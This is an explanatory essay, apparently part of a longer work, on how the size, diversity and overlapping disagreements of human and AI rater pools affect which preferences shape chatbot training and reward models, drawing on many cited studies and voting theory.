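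The panel's models from different companies shared nearly as many mistakes as its models from the same company, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent raters to 1.9. Asking a single model again adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

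Human labels were closer to independent in Kohli's comparison. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so 0.1 is a plausible figure for an example. But Kohli drew the labels at random from everyone's answers to an item, so the estimate could not show whether particular people made the same mistakes because they had similar backgrounds. The items were also closer to questions of fact than to conflicts of preference. Neither result measures how correlated the raters are in the datasets that companies use to train chatbots.

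The effective number is also a weaker guide to safety than it might seem, because it measures how much an average varies, not how often the average crosses one half. In the bloc model, a 30 per cent chance of moving together gives any two blocs a correlation of 0.3, so 101 blocs have an effective number of about 3.3. Yet their risk of an oppressive majority is 13 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for three independent blocs. A high effective number does not protect minorities either. If 90 per cent of the public would deny a minority something it needs, a large pool of independent raters will reproduce that majority very accurately.

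More raters make it easier to detect a small majority preference. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if 56 per cent of people prefer one model's answers to another's, it takes about 731 independent judgments to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the preference. Lee calls such limits a best case because dependence between judgments makes detection harder. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes on Chatbot Arena, 17.6 per cent were split 60 to 40 or closer. A developer with 50 judgments might mistake a 56 to 44 split for a tie and leave the model unchanged, whereas one with several thousand would probably detect the preference and could act on it. This helps a company choose between two models, but it does nothing for the 44 per cent, who may be worse off if the majority's preference harms them and the developer acts on it.

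### Where size does help a minority

A larger pool makes it easier to reach rare groups. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group, a random pool of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none of its members, while a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some. They will still be about one in a thousand raters, so they cannot win a vote, but the developer can ask them about the items that concern them.

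Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, studied how much data it takes to recover a minority's view. NUTMEG is a statistical method for datasets in which raters disagree. Older methods assume each item has one right answer, so they treat dissent as error. NUTMEG allows each group of raters its own answer and estimates how often each rater answers carelessly. It requires data on which group each rater belongs to.

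The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated raters, whose true opinions they set in advance. Each dataset had 150 raters and 500 items with two possible answers. On some items, which the paper calls divisive, the majority and the minority held opposite opinions, and on the rest they agreed. In the first experiment, the minority was 20 per cent of the pool and each item had five raters. As the share of divisive items rose, simple majority voting and four older statistical methods stayed accurate about the majority's answers but got worse at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, but it was less accurate for the minority because it had less data on them.

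The second experiment varied the minority's share from 10 to 50 per cent and the number of raters per item from 3 to 15. One item in five was divisive, and raters answered carelessly 10 per cent of the time on average. With a minority of 30 per cent, five raters per item were enough for NUTMEG to get the minority's view right 92 per cent of the time. With a minority of 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15 raters.

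A panel of five from the first pool and a panel of 15 from the second both contain 1.5 minority raters on average. Increasing the pool from 150 raters to 15,000 would not change this average if the shares and panel sizes stayed the same. This suggests that accuracy depends mainly on how many members of the group judge each item. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group has enough raters, rather than just collecting more ratings.

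The 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the two groups agreed on four fifths of the items, so a method that always gave the minority the majority's true opinion would have scored 80 per cent. NUTMEG got at least 60 per cent of the divisive items right, and possibly not many more. The experiment also increased each person's workload along with the number of raters per item. With 150 raters and 500 items, going from 3 to 15 raters per item raises the workload from about 10 items to about 50, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of who answers carelessly.

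Simulated minorities are also more united than real ones. When the researchers applied NUTMEG to real ratings, grouping people by gender, age, race or education, models trained on its output predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes or raw ratings. They found no significant difference for offensiveness. They suspect that views of what is offensive varied a great deal in that dataset, but not along the lines of those groups.

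Even when NUTMEG works, it produces a separate answer for each group, so a developer training a single model on one answer per item still has to choose between them. If the developer chooses the majority's answer, adding minority raters helps the developer understand the disagreement but doesn't change what the model learns from it.

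## How varied real rater pools are

Madison assumed that a larger republic would contain more interests. A company can check how varied its raters are by asking them who they are and what they think. Companies publish little about their own pools, but researchers have released several datasets that record who did the rating.

### Who has done the rating

Early pools were small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT described in 2022. Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset, from the same year, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 of them supplied most of the labels, which works out at more than 3,000 each on average.

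Researchers have since recruited far more widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains the judgments of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the same data, they came from 75 countries and were recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave, then talked to several models and scored their answers.

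Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They hired the raters through a data-labelling platform at 28 to 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education. Their comparison of the three datasets gives these figures:

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Raters per prompt |
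|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Broad recruitment brings in people from rare groups whom a small pool would miss, but neither of the newer pools is a random sample. Zhang and colleagues count only 473 of PRISM's raters and 2,215 of their own as belonging to samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has one rater and the dataset rarely shows how two people judge the same answer.

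A mass product's rater pool can be far larger than any of these, but it contains only the users who respond. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users and its members click thumbs-up or thumbs-down half as often as everyone else. They will supply about 5 per cent of the clicks, whether the chatbot has a million users or a billion. The company could correct for this if it knew which clicks came from the group, but often it won't know.

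### Country, language and education

Critics usually complain that rater pools represent too little of the world. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, says that preference data come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people, though she relies on earlier studies and does not count raters herself. Community Alignment is an exception, but only one of the three datasets in the table contains more than a trace of any language besides English.

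Zhang and colleagues tested how much variety more countries would add with a survey of 15,000 people, separate from their dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one struck a balance.

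Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures: secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. The researchers scored each choice 1 for the secular or self-expressive answer, 0 for the traditional or survival answer and 0.5 for the balanced one, then averaged each person's scores.

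In all five countries, most people's averages lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries differed little from one another, like the ten towns that all had the same debtor majority. On these questions, a company that could recruit in only one country would therefore get a pool about as varied as one from all five, provided it recruited from all parts of that society. More contentious requests might have divided the countries more sharply.

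Some of the spread within countries is probably due to chance. If the requests were split evenly between the two contrasts, each person's average on either one comes from about seven choices. Someone who picked among the three prepared answers at random would have an average at least 0.2 from the midpoint about a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the options to differ in these values, which let people disagree in ways that ordinary rating tasks may not.

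Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small language model on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, then measured how strongly it favoured the answers that raters had preferred over the ones they had rejected. In both datasets, the model tended to fit education groups with few raters less well. The test used only 425 examples per dataset, so the figures for the smallest groups rest on very few judgments. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a few dissenting raters count for little in training, and it appeared even in pools designed to be diverse.

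### Instructions, screening and working conditions

Companies write guidelines for hired raters so that different people will judge alike. Guidelines that work therefore remove some of the variety that recruiters brought in. That is reasonable when the raters are meant to apply the company's own judgment, but the company cannot then cite the size of the pool as evidence that many outlooks shaped the model.

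Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets used to train hate-speech detectors. Most are not for training chatbots, but their makers face the same choices about raters. The survey found that researchers can use training and meetings to bring a small, hand-picked pool to a uniform view of hate speech. Crowdsourced pools can be more varied, though size does not guarantee it. The makers of 78 datasets reported no demographic information about their raters, so nobody else can check how varied those pools were. In 48 datasets, the makers settled disagreements by simple majority, and in nine they discarded the items on which raters disagreed.

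Some dataset makers also test raters and reject those who fail. These tests can catch careless raters, but they can also remove careful ones with unusual views. If a test has ten items whose official answers match the majority's opinion, and the pass mark is eight, a thoughtful rater from a group that sees three of those items differently will score seven and be rejected. That group would be missing from the pool even if the pool were enormous and every rater in it were conscientious.

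Even removing raters who contradict themselves can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who gave different answers to equivalent questions in PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues think many inconsistent answers express no real preference, in which case removing them improves the data. But if some groups are inconsistent more often, perhaps because the instructions are in their second language, the filter also removes more of their votes.

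The same paper reviews older research in which the wording or order of questions changed people's answers. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. Effects like these can give a whole pool the same bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 55 per cent of people pick whichever they read first. If every rater in a large pool sees answer A first, A will win by about 55 to 45. Once someone notices this effect, it is easy to cancel out by having the software shuffle the order separately for each rater.

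Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could have a similar effect. Raters who spend days reviewing distressing material may start to reward different answers, and colleagues with the same employer and quotas may change in the same direction. They show mathematically that averaging does not remove such a shared shift, even if every rater judges independently. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because they propose an audit but report no results from one, and most public evidence on strain concerns content moderators, not people who compare chatbot answers.

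### Shared tastes and borrowed opinions

People with very different backgrounds may all like being agreed with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Recruiting in more countries would reduce this bias only if the new raters were less susceptible to it. Demographic balance doesn't measure this susceptibility, so a demographically diverse pool can still reward flattery almost unanimously.

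A preference for long answers could spread through a pool in the same way. The clearest sign here comes from automated evaluation, where Imai and colleagues report a "length-controlled" win rate alongside the ordinary one. Evaluators use this correction because AI graders tend to favour longer text. A preference for confident answers is harder to isolate, since confident answers are often also correct.

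Raters can also share an opinion because they got it from the same source. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected crowdworkers' answers to three prompts to compare AI writing with human writing. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a baseline. This was only a suspicion from a small pilot, and the task was writing, not rating. But workers paid by the task have the same reason to ask a chatbot which of two answers is better.

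A minority of such workers would be enough to greatly reduce a pool's effective size. Suppose 30 per cent of raters copy the same assistant, whose verdicts are no more representative than those of one person picked at random, and the rest judge independently. Two raters picked at random will both be copying 9 per cent of the time, so their verdicts will have a correlation of 0.09. By the formula for the effective number of raters, a thousand of them are then equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

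### When a model does the rating

Many developers now use a language model instead of human raters to judge answers. A single model can produce a million judgments overnight, but they all come from the same rater. Even Kohli's nine different AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Companies seldom publish what share of their ratings comes from AI graders, so it is unclear how far AI has replaced human raters. Anthropic was already using AI feedback in place of human labels for harmlessness in 2022, and GPT‑4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI graders have become routine. Imai and colleagues used GPT‑4 Turbo to decide which of two models had answered better. Schaeffer and colleagues used a single Anthropic model to sort responses by their ideas, even though they were studying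 whether AI models think alike.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts but replaced the 1,500 participants' choices with GPT‑4o's. This was reasonable because they wanted to test whether training could pick up a specific value when a judge applied it consistently. But a reader who saw only that a model had learned from PRISM data might assume that 1,500 people had shaped it.

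AI graders may also be less reliable where people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, 25 for each answer. The raters often disagreed, sometimes splitting almost evenly, which is evidence that even hired raters with a common task do not all think alike. The researchers then compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores tracked the human average less well on items where the raters disagreed and among answers of similar quality.

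Part of that drop is expected, because any measure of agreement falls when the items are nearly equal and small errors can change their order. An average also describes people poorly when they are split. Even so, a developer who replaces a divided panel with an AI grader gets one score and no sign that the panel would have been divided.

### What raters get to choose between

Raters with different preferences can express them only if the answers on offer differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. Whichever they pick, the data will not show what they wanted. Raters usually choose among answers that language models wrote, so the variety of those answers matters.

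Zhang and colleagues gave the requests from their survey to 21 leading models and had GPT‑4o place each answer on the same two scales of values. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of the human participants scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-minded answers in Hindi.

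The 41 per cent figure may overstate the gap between people and models. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which is where people were happiest with what a model would ordinarily have written. The AI judge also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. But neither problem explains why the models all lean the same way.

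Jiang and colleagues studied similarity more generally by having 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They used a program that turns text into numbers to measure how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

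Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these numbers are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and such pairs naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times as high, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

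Neither study has a trustworthy sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90 per cent of the original study's metaphors about time, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often as the models. Without reliable human answers, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the people who rate them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because it includes both people and models, although it compares people's choices with models' writing.

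Even a diverse rater pool can fail to protect minorities if the answers it rates are too similar. When models wrote sets of four answers independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values. In the other sets, raters with those values could not choose an answer that expressed them. Using several models did not solve the problem. PRISM's participants chose among answers from 21 models, but when Zhang and colleagues had GPT‑4o pick the preferred answers in that dataset according to a given value, none of four standard training methods reliably moved models towards that value.

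Zhang and colleagues tested an easy remedy, which was to ask one model for four answers at once and tell it that the answers should represent diverse values. Traditional values then appeared in 60 per cent of the sets and survival values in 53 per cent. Models fine-tuned on these more varied answers beat their original versions at expressing the chosen value about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time before. GPT‑4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment tested whether the data could convey a minority's preference, not whether real raters would express one. The researchers used the same method to write most of the answers that Community Alignment's raters compared in their opening exchanges.

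## Whether raters' disagreements overlap or cut across one another

Even a varied pool outvotes somebody on almost every question, so a minority's position depends partly on whether the same people lose each time. Divisions are cross-cutting when opponents on one issue are often allies on another, and reinforcing when the same people always oppose each other. Madison's argument depends on cross-cutting divisions, because a republic divided over twenty issues still has one permanent majority if the same people win on all of them.

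### Who loses, and how often

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that democracy is more stable where people's memberships pull them in different political directions. For example, a Catholic factory owner may side with Catholic workers over church schools and against them over wages. Having ties to both sides gives people a reason to be moderate. In 1967 Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan traced the parties of western Europe to four old conflicts: centre against outlying regions, church against state, farming against industry, and employers against workers.

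Suppose a population votes on two issues, and each vote splits 60 to 40. If people's views on the two issues are independent, 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) lose both votes, 48 per cent lose one and 36 per cent lose neither. If the divisions overlap completely, the same 40 per cent lose both votes and everyone else wins both.

The table extends the example to ten issues. In the middle row, 30 per cent of people follow a party on every issue, and 40 per cent of them belong to the losing party. Everyone else decides each issue separately.

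| Pattern | Lose both of two votes | Lose more than half of ten | Lose all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent issues | 16% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 30 per cent follow a party | 23% | 24% | 12% |
| Fully reinforcing | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The average person loses four votes out of ten in every row. Cross-cutting divisions spread the losses more evenly without reducing the total. That is fair only if the issues are about equally important, because winning nine votes about punctuation doesn't make up for losing one about your safety.

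Political scientists have measured the pattern in several ways. In *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970), Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor counted the pairs of people who are on the same side of one division and opposite sides of the other. In the example with two issues, about half of all pairs are like this if the issues are independent, and none are if the issues fully reinforce each other. Joel Selway's 2011 index is 1 minus Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly two classifications go together, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Selway's index is therefore 1 for independent issues, 0 for fully reinforcing ones and 0.7 for the middle row.

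To find out whether a rater pool has a permanent minority, it is better to count how often each person loses, because neither measure shows who loses. Suppose the 40 per cent who lose one vote and the 40 per cent who lose the other are entirely different people. Nobody loses twice, which is the best result for a minority, yet Selway's index is only 0.33 because a person's side on one issue strongly predicts their side on the other. Rae and Taylor's share also falls, to 32 per cent.

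### Why a lost vote is not final in politics

In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), the political scientist Nicholas Miller gave another reason for preferring cross-cutting divisions. He argued that they tend to produce cycles, in which for every possible outcome there is another that a majority prefers.

Suppose three groups of equal size each want a different measure. A group gains 3 points from its own measure and loses 1 from each of the others. If they vote on the measures separately, two groups oppose each one and nothing passes. But groups A and B can agree to pass both their measures, which gives each of them 2 points and leaves C with −2. C can then offer to help A repeal B's measure, which raises A to 3 and C to −1. B and C would then both gain by repealing A's measure, which would return everyone to zero.

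Miller thought voting cycles made democracies more stable, though many voting theorists saw them as a defect because the result depends on where the bargaining happens to stop. A group that loses today can hope to split the winners tomorrow, so it has a reason to stay in the system. When divisions reinforce one another, the losing group has no such hope, because the majority has no reason to break up.

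This works only for groups whose votes others need. If C had 1 per cent of the votes and A and B had nearly half each, C would matter only when A and B disagreed and needed a few more votes. Chinese residents in the 1880s had even less influence, because they could not vote.

Most of what gives losers hope in Miller's account is missing when a model is trained on raters' judgments. Developers do collect new ratings and retrain, but raters judge one item at a time and never learn who outvoted them, so they cannot give way on one issue in exchange for another they care about more. There are also no coalitions to split. If the raters' preferences and the mix of raters stay the same, the next round will go the same way as the last. Giving each answer a single score also rules out cycles, since scores put all the answers in one order.

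The lack of bargaining has one advantage for minorities. In the example, C suffered most when A and B made a deal, and separate votes would have spared it. Lipset's reason for moderation may also hold in part, because raters who have friends on both sides of an issue bring that experience to their work. But if a pool's majority is hostile to a group on some question, the group cannot bargain for a better result and can only hope to win on other questions.

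### Safety ratings by race, gender and age

DICES is a good dataset for studying whether raters' disagreements overlap or cut across one another because the same people rated every conversation in its smaller part. According to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), those 350 conversations were between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it into saying something unsafe. Raters in the United States answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias and other problems in each conversation, and a single objection made the rating "unsafe". The researchers recruited raters to balance age and race, then dropped 19 of the 123 for poor work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60 per cent were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure.

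In one conversation, a person says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white raters. The whole pool voted 61 to 35 for unsafe, with the rest unsure, so Black raters were on the winning side. A pool of only white raters like these would not have had a majority for unsafe. However, the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and one would expect race to matter when the subject is lynching.

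Homan and colleagues then looked for patterns in about 101,000 judgements of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters in the United States and India. They found no clear differences between most racial groups once they held other characteristics constant. Men and women probably differed, but the researchers estimated only a 38 per cent chance that the difference was large. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call one safe.

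These differences are real but explain a limited share of the variation in ratings. Demographic characteristics and the round of data collection together accounted for about 28 per cent, or about 30 per cent when race could interact with the other characteristics. Demographics alone must account for less, because the three rounds used partly different conversations and the round was associated with the largest differences. The paper is also inconsistent about age. According to the text, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a caption, unsafe ratings fell with age.

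*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. It scores agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, then divides the score within the group by the score between members and outsiders. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with one another.

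In DICES, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant ratio. White men had the highest ratio, at 1.26. White women had one of the lowest, at 0.75, and Asian women had the lowest, at 0.54. White men tended to agree with one another, while white women often agreed more with people outside their group, so white raters did not form a bloc and the divisions cut across one another. The groups were very small, with nine white men and nine Asian women, and only the ratio for white men remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They attribute that ratio to white men's strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one.

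Even among white men, agreement was only 0.22, compared with 0.17 between them and everyone else. If disagreements in DICES reinforced one another along racial or gender lines, agreement within groups would be far higher.

The same researchers studied D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight regions rated how offensive social media posts were. Region mattered more here than age or gender usually did. The ratio was 1.36 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North Americans, but close to 1 for the regions centred on India and China. Older raters in the China-centred region had a ratio of 2.2, so a region without a shared view can contain a group that has one. Agreement was again low overall, at 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between them and people elsewhere.

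### Averages and individuals

A difference between two groups' averages may be of little use for predicting any one member's judgment. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another call a comment toxic. A large study would easily detect the gap, but "toxic" is still the best guess for any member of either group, so knowing the group would not improve the guess. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

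Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much information about raters' groups helps a model that already accounts for each rater individually. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Stanford data on toxic comments and trained a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they repeated this with raters assigned to groups at random. For men, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. The differences between the models were not statistically significant for any group.

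The groups may still think differently. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong link between demographics and toxicity ratings in the same Stanford data, especially for age, and a weak link in DICES. Both results can be right, because age can shift the average rating without adding any information beyond a person's past ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues also left out race, and they expected groups to matter more for comments aimed at those groups than for toxicity in general.

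Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues covered more subjects in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later experiment that combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 2,614 raters and 147,297 ratings. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text plus either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an identification number for the rater. Demographics improved the predictions a little, but the identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference.

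When the researchers tested the model on people it had not seen in training, adding demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain had come mainly from raters whose unusual combinations of characteristics identified them individually. But there may still be a pattern that the model failed to learn, and the experiment did not include political or moral views, which may matter more than age or education.

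Other work mostly agrees that demographics are a weak guide, except on certain subjects. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, concludes that group identity matters particularly for socially charged tasks but does not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

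*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports stronger group patterns. Its model placed raters who labelled hate speech similarly near one another on a map, where several demographic characteristics formed visible patterns. However, the model calculated each rater's position from their demographic characteristics, so the method may have produced some of the clustering.

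*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice, reached a more reassuring result than its data can support. The study recruited 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. For each of 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies, ten raters chose between two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. The share of choices that expressed the trait hardly varied by nationality, age or gender. English and American raters both chose the empathetic action 42 per cent of the time. The largest gap between sizeable groups was 6 points, between the youngest raters and those aged 45 to 54 on empathy.

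Those figures are averages over many dilemmas. Two groups could each choose the assertive action half the time and still disagree about every dilemma. Similar averages are evidence that no group is much more assertive than another, but not that the groups agree or that their disagreements cut across one another. Ten raters per dilemma are also too few to compare small groups on any single dilemma.

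### Permanent minorities without a shared background

Raters' disagreements may not be mostly cross-cutting, even when demographic patterns are weak. The 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues also showed that individuals are fairly consistent, since knowing who a rater is helps a great deal in predicting what they will say about a new text. Someone who is consistently stricter than others may lose repeatedly, even if strict people are equally common among men and women, young and old.

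If raters differ only in how strict they are, the one in the middle is never on the losing side, and the strictest and most lenient lose most often. There is a hint in DICES that strict raters lose regularly. In 30 per cent of its conversations, or about 105, a safety expert said "unsafe" while the majority of raters said "safe". The opposite happened in only 4 per cent. The raters who objected in those conversations lost even though the expert agreed with them. If they were largely the same people each time, their losses accumulated. Anyone with the data could check by counting how often each rater was outvoted and comparing the spread with what chance would produce.

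Hate-speech data also suggest that people apply different thresholds. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied 20,148 posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. On 42.6 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Raters had also marked the words behind their decisions, and in 73.1 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, the marked words overlapped substantially. These raters had probably noticed the same thing and judged its severity differently. Since the dataset has no demographic information and only three raters per post, it cannot show who tends to be outvoted or rule out careless answers.

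Disagreements about ordinary chatbot answers are mostly less serious. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of comparisons in one and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers sorted a sample of these disputes by cause, allowing more than one for each. Length was a cause in 38 per cent of the sample from one dataset and 44 per cent from the other, and formatting in 20 and 32 per cent. Disputes over whether to comply or refuse made up only about 5 per cent.

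People who like short answers probably come from every background, so they would not show up as a demographic group. Yet in a pool that prefers long answers, they lose every comparison that length decides. Ten thousand comparisons may involve only a few distinct issues. If so, the ten votes in the table are closer to one vote counted ten times. Repeated losses matter little when the issue is length, but they could matter a great deal to a person who is unusually vulnerable to flattery or wants firmer warnings about self-harm.

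### Political sorting

Demographic and ideological groups are most likely to become permanent opponents in politics. Since about the 1970s, American conservatives have increasingly become Republicans and liberals Democrats, which political scientists call sorting. As sorting increases, people who disagree about taxes are more likely to disagree about abortion and guns too, and fewer people have allies on both sides.

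*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tests how far politics divides people who label social media posts about US elections. The researchers measured the link between raters' characteristics and their labels with Cramér's V, the statistic Selway used. Political ideology had the strongest reported link, at 0.27 for labeling posts as speculation and 0.17 for labeling them as hate speech. Education and area of residence had links of about 0.07 to 0.15.

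Even a correlation of 0.27 is far too weak to produce reinforcing divisions. If two issues each correlate with ideology at 0.27 and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at only about 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07. With two votes that split 60 to 40, about 18 per cent of people would then lose both, compared with 16 per cent if the issues were independent. But these raters were classifying posts. Raters who compare two chatbot answers about abortion express something closer to a political opinion, so sorting would probably affect them more.

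A large permanent minority can also exist when the link between issues is modest. In the middle row of the table, any two issues have a link of only 0.3, but 12 per cent of people lose all ten votes because some people always vote the same way. If everyone instead leaned slightly towards one side or the other, the average link could be the same, but under one common model only about 4 per cent would lose every vote. Researchers would need to follow individuals across many issues to tell these cases apart.

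On present evidence, race, gender and age mostly cut across one another in safety ratings, though race can matter a lot when the subject is racist violence. Ideology is the most likely source of overlapping divisions on political subjects, and differences in strictness or taste could create them on almost any subject. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends recruiting raters by the characteristics that divide people on a given task. For political requests, that would mean balancing a pool by ideology as well as by age and gender. Recruiting in more American states would add less variety than Madison expected from a larger territory, because sorted Republicans in Oregon and Georgia tend to take the same side on everything.

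## How a reward model combines raters who disagree

Raters will disagree however carefully a company mixes its rater pool, but the company still has to give each answer a single score. Few developers deliberately choose a voting rule to do this. Most instead fit a formula that treats disagreement as error, which turns out to combine the ratings according to an eighteenth-century voting rule.

### The voting rule inside the formula

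Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to raters' choices means making a total called the loss as small as possible. If r(w) is the score of the answer a rater chose and r(l) is the score of the answer the rater turned down, that comparison adds this amount to the loss:

log(1 + e^−(r(w) − r(l)))

Each rater's choice adds an amount to the loss that is close to zero when the chosen answer's score is far ahead, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger when the chosen answer is behind. Raters who disagree therefore pull the scores in opposite directions. If 80 raters out of 100 choose A over B, widening A's lead lowers 80 of these amounts and raises the other 20. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of a rater choosing A is exactly 80 per cent, which requires a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

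With three or more answers, one score per answer usually can't match the percentage of raters who prefer one answer to the other in every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each answer any score, the scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often raters prefer it to an alternative drawn at random from those on offer.

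The proof is short. Change the score of one answer, A, by a tiny amount and leave the others alone. If the loss is already as small as possible, the change makes no difference to it, and calculus turns that condition into an equation:

average over alternatives z of 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(z))) = average over alternatives z of the share of raters who prefer A to z

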